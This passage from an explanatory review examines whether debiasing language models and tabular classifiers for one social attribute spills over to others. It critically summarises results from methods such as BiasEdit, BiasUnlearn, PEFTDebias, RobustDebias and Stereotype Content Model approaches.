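| Disability | 61.7 → 58.3 | 86.7 → 75.0 | 56.7 → 48.3 |

Across all five models, including two French ones, 26 of the 35 untargeted scores moved closer to 50 and nine moved further away. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that social biases are probably correlated inside the models, so reducing the prominent ones also partly reduces the others.

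Fine-tuning may have weakened the models' preferences in general, which would push scores in every category towards 50. The targeted scores, for gender and race, moved closer to 50 in seven of ten cases, about the same rate as the untargeted ones. If the method had worked by changing what the models had learned about gender and race, it should have done better on those two.

CrowS-Pairs can't detect this kind of damage because it has no unrelated sentences to compare against. StereoSet has them, but Lan and colleagues report only its stereotype scores. They found that performance on a set of language-understanding tasks barely changed, with BERT's average going from 79.2 to 79.1. However, BERT was trained further for each task, which might have repaired some of the damage.

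The average also hides some large movements away from 50. TinyBERT was nearly neutral on sexual orientation at 47.6 and ended at 65.5. The French model CamemBERT went from 62.1 to 77.3 on disability. Of the 26 scores that moved closer to 50, nine crossed it, including CamemBERT's nationality score, which went from 62.5 to 37.9. That counts as an improvement because the score ended 0.4 points closer to 50, although the model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite about as strongly.

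Some categories contain very few sentence pairs. The disability scores for the English models are consistent with a total of 60 pairs, so BERT's improvement from 61.7 to 58.3 amounts to two pairs. Lan and colleagues give no error bars for these results.

Raj and colleagues also found that debiasing carried over to other attributes, this time in larger and newer models. They trained models on examples that correct gender stereotypes step by step, then measured bias on attributes missing from the training data. That bias fell by up to 14.8%, and none of the five correction strategies increased it on average.

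The training may account for little of the improvement. In the main experiments, where the examples covered nine attributes, Raj and colleagues tested training alone on three models with six bias measures each. Of the 18 results, only two were clear improvements, one was a clear deterioration, and 15 were inconclusive. Self-revision, the more effective part of the method, prompts the model to look for stereotypes about any group, so it probably helps with more than gender.

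### Trade-offs in classifiers for tabular data

Researchers have studied spillover on a larger scale in classifiers that use tables of personal data. In *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 debiasing methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit and healthcare, each with two sensitive attributes, such as sex and race. They debiased four types of classifier for one attribute and measured three kinds of fairness gap for the other, which gave 120 scenarios per method.

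Fairness for the untargeted attribute got worse in 57.5% of scenarios on average and in 88.3% for the worst method. These figures include deteriorations of any size, and noise alone would produce one about half the time. Deteriorations that were both large and statistically significant occurred in 29.1% of scenarios on average.

Reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence to balance groups and outcomes, caused large deteriorations in 2.5% of scenarios, while Fair-SMOTE, which creates new examples to balance the groups, caused them in 63.3%. Chen and colleagues explain that balancing the data for one attribute can make it less balanced for another.

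The same could happen to a text corpus. Suppose it has 80 sentences about White men, 20 about Black men, 38 about White women and 2 about Black women. Including each sentence about a woman 2.5 times on average gives 100 sentences for each gender, but the share of sentences about Black people falls from 15.7% to 12.5%.

Changing decisions directly can be worse. One method that Chen and colleagues tested gives people near the classifier's cutoff good outcomes if they are in the disadvantaged group and bad outcomes if they are in the advantaged one. The table shows a made-up lender that uses this method to close the gap between men and women, with 100 applicants in each of the four groups.

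| | Loans before | Loans after |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 60 | 60 |
| White women | 50 | 60 |
| Non-white men | 50 | 40 |
| Non-white women | 40 | 40 |
| Gap between men and women (points) | 10 | 0 |
| Gap between white and non-white applicants (points) | 10 | 20 |

The lender now treats men and women equally, but the racial gap has doubled. Non-white men lost loans because they count as advantaged by sex, and white women gained loans because they count as disadvantaged by sex. Non-white women, the worst-off group from the start, gained no loans.

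Chen and colleagues also found less harm where the advantaged groups overlapped more, with a correlation of −0.64 across ten tasks. This fits the gradient account, since two goals that favour the same people should conflict less often. But the evidence is limited because the ten tasks come from only five datasets, and the attributes in each are almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10. Two healthcare datasets have nearly identical correlations between attributes, but the untargeted attribute got worse in 64–74% of scenarios on one and 49–52% on the other.

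Targeting both attributes at once reduced accuracy only slightly more than targeting one, by an average of 2.4% compared with 2.1%. The loss in F1, which is more sensitive to errors on the rarer outcome, roughly doubled from 0.8% to 1.7%.

A table of loan applicants has two labelled attributes and one decision, while a language model has to represent thousands of social categories that no one has labelled. The percentages from the lending example therefore don't apply to language models, but the example is still relevant because any system that makes decisions about people can close one gap by widening another.

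### Groups defined by both race and gender

The lender example also shows why testing each attribute separately isn't enough. Suppose a model gives equally qualified White men and White women an average score of 80, Black men 77 and Black women 83. If the groups are the same size, Black and White applicants both average 80, so a test for racial bias shows no gap. A test for gender bias shows that women average 3 points more than men, but not that the entire gap comes from Black applicants.

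Two hiring audits summarised in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) suggest that real models do something similar. An and colleagues (2025) gave more than 360,000 randomised résumés to models including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models scored Black men lower and favoured Black women. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested systems that search for résumés by comparing embeddings. These systems favoured names associated with White people in 85% of comparisons, and Black men again did worst.

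A newer audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), uses pairs of résumés that differ in the race or gender they signal. It compares 24,024 Black–White pairs per model, and 48,048 male–female pairs split equally between two racial groups, so that one can check whether the gender gap is the same in both. The racial gap in callbacks is

gap = 100 × (b − c) / n

where n is the number of pairs, b is the number in which only the White applicant gets a callback, and c is the number in which only the Black applicant does. If b = 600 and c = 360, the gap is 1.0 percentage point with a standard error of about 0.13. A test this large can detect spillover that would be invisible in 78 StereoSet items.

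Comparing two groups doesn't show whether a model rewards one or penalises the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) addresses this by including the same résumés without names. One version of Gemini scored an underqualified candidate lower with either a male or a female name than with no name, which a comparison of men with women could have missed. A version of DeepSeek gave a human resources candidate a higher score only when the name was female. The direction of the effects varied between models, for race as well as gender, so an audit of one model doesn't reliably show how another behaves.

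The audits can't show that the preference for Black women comes from excessive debiasing, although *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes it as overcorrection. A commercial model has gone through pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training, and any of these could have produced the pattern. To identify the cause, an auditor would need to run the same résumés through the model just before and just after a debiasing step, and through a copy given the same amount of training on unaltered text instead.

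## Training designs meant to keep bias from moving

Several designs are meant to prevent overcorrection or spillover by changing the loss, the mix of training text or which weights are updated. Most improve bias scores, but the studies usually train on every attribute they test. Their results therefore show whether debiasing extends to new sentences, but not whether it affects untargeted attributes. Only some of the studies compare against plain fine-tuning on the same text, which accounted for much of the apparent benefit of swapping group terms.

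### Penalising changes to other predictions

Training on a sensitive-token subset gives a model no reason to keep its other predictions as they were. A retention term supplies one by penalising changes on text that the debiasing should leave alone. BiasEdit, one of the four methods that Chand and colleagues tested for spillover, has such a term. In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys". The stereotyped word is "soft", the anti-stereotyped word is "determined" and the meaningless word is "fish". The loss is

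L = KL(P_soft ‖ P_determined) + KL(P_determined ‖ P_soft) + λ · KL(P_fish before ‖ P_fish after)

The first two terms shrink as the model treats the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences more alike. The third grows if the edit changes the model's predictions for the meaningless sentence. BiasEdit uses this loss to train small editor networks rather than the language model itself. The editors convert the gradient of the first two terms into a change to a few of the language model's weight matrices, usually near its output.

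The retention term preserves much of the model's language modeling ability. Without it, GPT-2-medium's gender SS on StereoSet ended at 52.6, close to ideal, but its LMS fell from 93.4 to 41.0, which is worse than random ranking. With the term, the SS was 49.4 and the LMS was 84.6. Larger models also lost some ability. Llama 3 8B's gender SS went from 72.3 to 49.2, but its LMS fell by 13.4 points and its accuracy on a reading-comprehension test fell from 70.0% to 65.2%.

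These scores probably overstate how well the debiasing generalises, because the model seems to be scored on sentences used to compute the edit. Xu and colleagues compute each edit from a batch of test sentences and average the scores over all the edits. They compared BiasEdit with CDA only on GPT-2-medium, where CDA lowered the gender SS from 65.6 to 63.3, and they did not try plain fine-tuning on the same StereoSet sentences.

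The retention term covers only meaningless continuations, so an edit could change what the model predicts about age or disability without any penalty. A developer worried about spillover could add sentences about untargeted attributes to the term, but this experiment didn't include any.

### The synonym test

An edit that equalises "soft" and "determined" should also work for their near-synonyms. Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped words with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. The table shows the SS before and after editing.

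| Model | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 52.5 → 52.5 | 53.7 → 48.5 | 64.3 → 55.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 51.8 → 51.8 | 54.4 → 50.3 | 58.9 → 54.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.2 → 58.2 | 52.9 → 49.5 | 53.5 → 58.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.4 → 49.2 | 58.8 → 53.5 | 58.2 → 51.1 |

With synonyms in place of the original words, race scores improved in all four models and religion scores in three. But editing moved Mistral from near neutrality on gender to a clear preference for the stereotype, and it worsened Mistral's religion score. On the original wording, the same method had lowered Mistral's gender stereotype score (SS) from 70.2 to 46.2, a slight overcorrection. A developer who tested only that wording would have missed the shift toward the stereotype in the synonyms.

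The gender column is also a weak test because replacing words with synonyms had already lowered the four models' gender scores from 65–73 to 45–53 before any editing. WordNet often supplies a synonym that fits the sentence badly or no longer carries the stereotype, so there was little gender bias left to remove.

Some of the published figures may also be copying errors. Llama's three scores after editing are within 0.01 of its scores on the original wording, and the value 58.17 appears three times, including both of Mistral's bad results. The test is worth repeating before anyone uses it as evidence either way.

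### Stopping at neutrality

BiasEdit aims for equal probabilities. BiasUnlearn takes the simpler approach of pushing against the stereotype until the score reaches 50 and then reversing. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained it on StereoSet sentences about gender, profession, race and religion.

Its loss has three parts. One lowers the probability of stereotyped sentences, another trains the model to predict anti-stereotyped ones, and a KL term keeps predictions on unrelated text close to the original. The forgetting part resembles DPO with only the rejected answer:

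L_forget = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log [π(text) / π₀(text)])

If β is 0.1, this loss starts at 13.86 and falls to 13.18 when a stereotyped sentence has become half as probable. The downward push on the sentence's probability weakens as that probability drops, which makes training more stable than maximising the prediction error.

Liu and colleagues guard against overcorrection in two ways. They mix a few anti-stereotyped sentences into the set to be forgotten, to push the model somewhat in both directions. They also check the SS for each attribute during training. When one falls below 50, they swap that attribute's two sets, so that the model forgets the anti-stereotyped sentences and learns the stereotyped ones.

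Overall SS values for four models ended between 49.9 and 51.7, and the LMS fell by at most 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-large for 1,000 steps with parts of the method removed. The SS ended at 43.1 without the KL term and 44.7 without the mixed-in sentences, compared with 53.7 for the full method, so both parts seem to limit overcorrection. The comparison did not include a version without the swapping, so the swapping's contribution is unknown.

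The main text also does not make clear whether the development set that triggers the swap is separate from StereoSet's development set, which served as the test set. If they overlap, the stopping rule partly accounts for the StereoSet scores near 50. Overlap would not explain the results on CrowS-Pairs, where all 12 scores for gender, race and religion ended within three points of 50.

Liu and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning on the same data, using equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Fine-tuning rarely brought Llama 3 8B's overall SS below 50, and it debiased the model less than BiasUnlearn did. DPO kept lowering the score, so it would overcorrect unless someone stopped training at the right moment. For this comparison, they reported only the overall SS, which can't show whether scores for individual attributes moved in different directions.

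### Where one-sided training text fails to generalise

BiasUnlearn's other baseline shows that simpler training can have uneven results. Liu and colleagues call this baseline CDA, but it fine-tunes the model on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences, which keep the group and change the attribute. The table gives stereotype scores before and after this training. The ideal score is 50.

| Model | Attribute | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
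|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-large | Gender | 65.3 → 67.1 | 59.2 → 59.9 |
| GPT-2-large | Race | 63.0 → 47.2 | 62.2 → 58.5 |
| GPT-2-large | Religion | 61.6 → 51.7 | 71.4 → 71.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Gender | 69.8 → 52.0 | 63.0 → 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | Race | 66.3 → 47.2 | 54.7 → 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Religion | 57.2 → 45.4 | 69.5 → 71.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gender | 75.3 → 69.1 | 60.3 → 40.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Race | 65.2 → 54.1 | 59.1 → 55.4 |
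| Llama 3 8B | Religion | 64.7 → 55.7 | 74.3 → 51.4 |

Mistral's religion score overshot on StereoSet and got slightly worse on CrowS-Pairs. On gender, Llama strongly favours stereotypes on one benchmark and anti-stereotypes on the other. Part of this disagreement comes from the benchmarks' different designs, but BiasUnlearn brought both scores close to 50 with the same training set.

The training also raised the LMS of all four models by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Liu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, since a few thousand sentences are unlikely to have made the models better at language. The higher LMS helps the baseline almost tie with BiasUnlearn on ICAT for GPT-2-large and Mistral.

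These results don't measure spillover to untrained attributes, because the training covered every attribute that the benchmarks scored. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that debiasing for one attribute may also affect related ones, such as race and religion.

### Keeping the debiasing in a separate module

BiasUnlearn stores its changes in LoRA matrices, which a developer can detach and add to another copy of the model. Liu and colleagues trained the matrices on the base version of Llama 3 8B and added them to the instruction-tuned version, whose overall SS fell from 66.0 to 50.8. For Mistral, it fell from 65.2 to 53.6.

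They conclude that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will also be essentially unbiased. That doesn't follow, because they added the matrices after instruction tuning, so no later training could undo them. Steed and colleagues' biography classifiers show that the order of debiasing and fine-tuning matters.

In *PEFTDebias*, Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023) trained a small module on text with the group terms swapped, then froze it while they fine-tuned the rest of BERT for a task. The frozen module was meant to keep the debiasing in place as the other weights changed.

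The benefit depended on the type of module. On occupation classification, the gender gap in recognition rates was 13.1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 12.9 when training on swapped text had updated the whole model. The gap was 12.0 with prompt tuning, which adds a few learned vectors to the input, and 13.7 with LoRA. For hate speech, prompt tuning roughly halved the difference in false-positive rates for posts that mention a racial group, from 1.01 to 0.54, and the F1 score fell from 68.8 to 67.2.

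The modules worked less well on other datasets, even for the same attribute. On a second hate-speech dataset, the difference in false-positive rates was 0.34 without a module and between 0.31 and 0.34 with one. On a test where the right answer about gender is always "neutral", prompt tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 2% to 21%, while the other three modules left it at 1% or 2%.

Agarwal and colleagues used ordinary task training as a baseline but did not test a module trained on the same text without swaps. They did not check whether a gender module changed racial bias. A frozen module limits the debiasing to certain weights, but its output still passes through the rest of the network, so it could affect other attributes.

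### Training on the group with the highest loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group with few sentences has little influence on the result. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead:

min over θ of [max over g of E_g(loss(θ))]

Here θ denotes the model's weights, and E_g is the average over group g's sentences. Suppose training could produce either of two models.

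| | Gender loss | Religion loss | Average, 80% gender text | Average, 50% gender text | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.64 | 1.70 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training selects A when 80% of the sentences are about gender, and B when the text is evenly split. DRO selects B in both cases because B's worst loss is 1.8, compared with 3.0 for A. In principle, this makes DRO less sensitive to the mix of groups in a training subset.

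However, a low loss means only that the model predicts the text accurately, so the approach can reduce bias only if the text itself treats groups evenly. HolisticBias does this to some extent because its templates combine many descriptions with many nouns, as in "What do you think of middle-aged dads?"

Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, hid the noun in sentences from the HolisticBias dataset and trained four small masked models to predict it. Their method, RobustDebias, first sorts the sentences into six clusters with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. It gives more weight to sentences from rare categories, then concentrates on the largest losses within the clusters. They say it needs no word lists, but HolisticBias is built from one, and the weights depend on the dataset's category labels.

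The experiments used three mixes of training text. The first had 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion. The second added body type, age and ability, which reduced the original three attributes to 23% of the text. The third instead added three smaller categories (socioeconomic class, nationality and sexual orientation), which left the original three at 67%. The table gives the StereoSet SS for plain fine-tuning and for RobustDebias on the same text.

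| Model | Method | Three attributes | Plus three large categories | Plus three small categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Plain | 59.2 | 63.9 | 61.5 |
| BERT | RobustDebias | 52.3 | 56.5 | 54.3 |
| RoBERTa | Plain | 65.1 | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| RoBERTa | RobustDebias | 54.9 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| DistilBERT | Plain | 59.2 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| DistilBERT | RobustDebias | 53.8 | 54.0 | 53.1 |
| ALBERT | Plain | 62.4 | 70.2 | 69.9 |
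| ALBERT | RobustDebias | 55.9 | 56.2 | 56.0 |

RobustDebias had a lower SS in every comparison, by 5 to 14 points, and a similar or better LMS in most. Both methods used the same sentences, so the text alone can't explain the difference. For three of the models, changing the mix barely affected RobustDebias, as the theory predicts.

BERT was the exception, as adding the three large categories raised its SS by 4.2 points with RobustDebias, almost as much as the 4.8 points with plain fine-tuning. Other tests showed the same weakness. For example, BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for religion rose from 50.9 to 62.9. Training on age and body type can therefore undo some of the debiasing for religion, even with a method designed to protect small groups.

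Several details make the size of the effect uncertain. The results tables give no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so they can't show whether plain training increased bias, as Gandhi and colleagues suggest it did. Gandhi and colleagues write in one place that they trained each model once and in another that the results are averages over five runs. As written, the formula for one of the DRO baselines weights each group's loss by the group's share of the batch, which gives the ordinary average, yet this baseline's SS for RoBERTa is 6.5 points lower than with plain training. Either the code differs from the formula or the scores are very noisy.

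Gandhi and colleagues measured bias on gender, race and religion, which were in all three training mixes. They did not measure bias on age, body type or ability, or on any attribute missing from the training text.

### Penalising many categories at once

Another way to prevent spillover is to target as many attributes as possible. Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Weights*, built a lexicon of 159 word groups in 11 social categories and penalised unequal probabilities within each group. They applied it to diffusion language models, which fill in a fully masked answer over several steps, often multiple words at a time and out of order.

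One version of the penalty is the variance of the group words' log-probabilities. If two words have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, their logarithms differ by ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the variance is (1.10 / 2)² ≈ 0.30. A second version is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the words' relative shares, here 75% and 25%, and an even split. It is only about 0.034, so Saito and colleagues gave it a weight of 30 instead of 1.

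The training set was 10,000 questions from Open-BBQ, a version of BBQ in which the model reasons before it answers, and the test set was 10,000 others. The control was plain fine-tuning on the correct answers. The table shows bias scores for the model LLaDA-8B on ambiguous questions. A score of 0 is ideal. The pair penalty compares only the two people in each question, and the lexicon penalty is the Jensen–Shannon version.

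| Category | Original | Answers only | Answers + pair penalty | Answers + lexicon penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.465 | 0.118 | 0.145 | 0.003 |
| Physical appearance | 0.366 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.361 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Disability | 0.261 | 0.082 | 0.022 | 0.000 |
| Religion | 0.157 | 0.108 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| Mean of all 11 | 0.171 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

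Plain fine-tuning achieved more than 80% of the average reduction in bias. The lexicon penalty removed most of the remaining bias, especially for age and religion. Accuracy on questions with a definite answer rose from 94.2% to 99.0%, so the model didn't simply learn to answer "can't be determined" every time. But the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, and the model trained on all 11 categories, so this tests whether training reduces bias in the categories it covers, not whether it affects bias in others.

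A separate experiment compared word lists, using a training method in which the model learns from its own predictions at later steps of writing an answer. A broad list reduced bias more than a narrow one. The overall bias score was 0.072 without a penalty, 0.062 with the pair penalty and 0.024 with the full-lexicon penalty. Both penalties were the variance version.

The reason is less clear, because some of the groups make little sense. The program sorted words by frequency and part of speech, so it put "healthy" with "old" and "young", and "plumber" with "gay" and "queer". The penalty also made the model use listed words less, and their average total probability fell from 0.0011 to 0.0006. Saito and colleagues found that the probabilities within groups also became more even, so avoiding the words is probably not the whole explanation. They did not measure whether the effect extended to words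 outside the lexicon, where Garg and colleagues found a large gap for their own penalty.

### Bias that returns when the sampling changes

Users can speed up a diffusion model by having it fill in more tokens (words or parts of words) at each step. Saito and colleagues tested 24 combinations of the number of tokens per step and two other settings. Across these combinations, the original LLaDA-8B's bias score on ambiguous questions ranged from 0.095 to 0.153. After plain fine-tuning, it ranged from 0.006 to 0.169.

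The next table compares the default setting, which fills in one token per step, with a fast one that fills in eight adjacent tokens at once. The last column gives the share of answers in the wrong format, which the bias score does not count.

| Training | Bias, default | Bias, fast | Wrong format, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.122 | 0.130 | 20% |
| Answers only | 0.015 | 0.169 | 41% |
| Answers + pair penalty | 0.017 | 0.224 | 59% |
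| Answers + lexicon penalty | 0.000 | 0.037 | 1% |

All three kinds of training appear to reduce bias at the default setting, but at the fast setting two of the three models are more biased than the original. Some of this may be a selection effect, since roughly half of their answers don't count toward the score, but a user who chose that setting would still receive the biased ones. The lexicon penalty held up much better on this model, but on a related model, LLaDA-1.5, adding it to plain fine-tuning made the scores vary more between settings.

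Models that generate text from left to right don't have these settings, but Saito and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models' bias scores changed with temperature and other sampling choices. A debiased model's score at one setting is therefore weak evidence about how it behaves at another.

### Warmth and competence instead of groups

All the designs so far need examples or words for each group. The Stereotype Content Model, from social psychology, proposes that people judge groups mainly by warmth (whether their intentions seem good) and competence (whether they seem able to act on them). If most stereotypes lie along these two dimensions, one could weaken the link between groups and both dimensions with fewer examples or words, and without a separate method for each group.

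Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model*, tested this on static word embeddings. They took 15 word pairs for each dimension, such as "sociable" and "unsociable" or "able" and "unable", found the directions that separate them, and reduced every word vector's component along those directions. The method uses projection rather than fine-tuning, so there was no training text to compare. But the pairs mention no gender, race or age, so the evaluation tests the method on groups it did not target.

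The bias measure ranks professions by their similarity to each of two groups, such as men and women, and correlates the two rankings. A correlation of 1, meaning identical rankings, is ideal. The table compares warmth and competence words with words for the attribute itself, using two kinds of projection.

| Attribute | Original | Full projection, own words | Full projection, warmth and competence | Partial projection, own words | Partial projection, warmth and competence |
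|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Race | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Age | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

With partial projection, the general words did almost as well as the specific ones. Omrani and colleagues conclude that warmth and competence can capture all three kinds of bias. But full projection removes the same directions completely and mostly achieves little, which suggests another explanation. Partial projection also adds the same average vector to every word. This gives all words something in common and could make the two rankings agree whichever direction is used. The paper doesn't repeat the test with random word pairs, which would help settle the question.

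Removing such general dimensions also lowered accuracy on a standard analogy test, from 0.39 to 0.29. Accuracy fell to 0.31 when only gender was removed, and to 0.25 when gender, race and age were removed together. The method therefore preserves more information than group-specific debiasing only when a developer wants to debias several attributes. A later paper, *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model* (Omrani, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2023), again reports performance comparable to group-specific methods.

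The design closest to subset training comes from Ungless and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*. They fine-tuned a language model so that words for groups lost their association with warmth and competence, while words such as "friendly" kept theirs. They report fewer stereotypes and no harm to performance on downstream tasks.

The procedure from Ungless and colleagues still requires names for the groups, but not a list of stereotypes about each one. It assumes that the model represents every marginalised group as both cold and incompetent. Real stereotypes often portray a group as warm but incapable, or as capable but cold. The researchers argue that the procedure does no harm when a group is already neutral on one dimension. If the model already represents a group favourably on one dimension, a developer would need to score warmth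 and competence separately, because an average could hide overcorrection on one of them.
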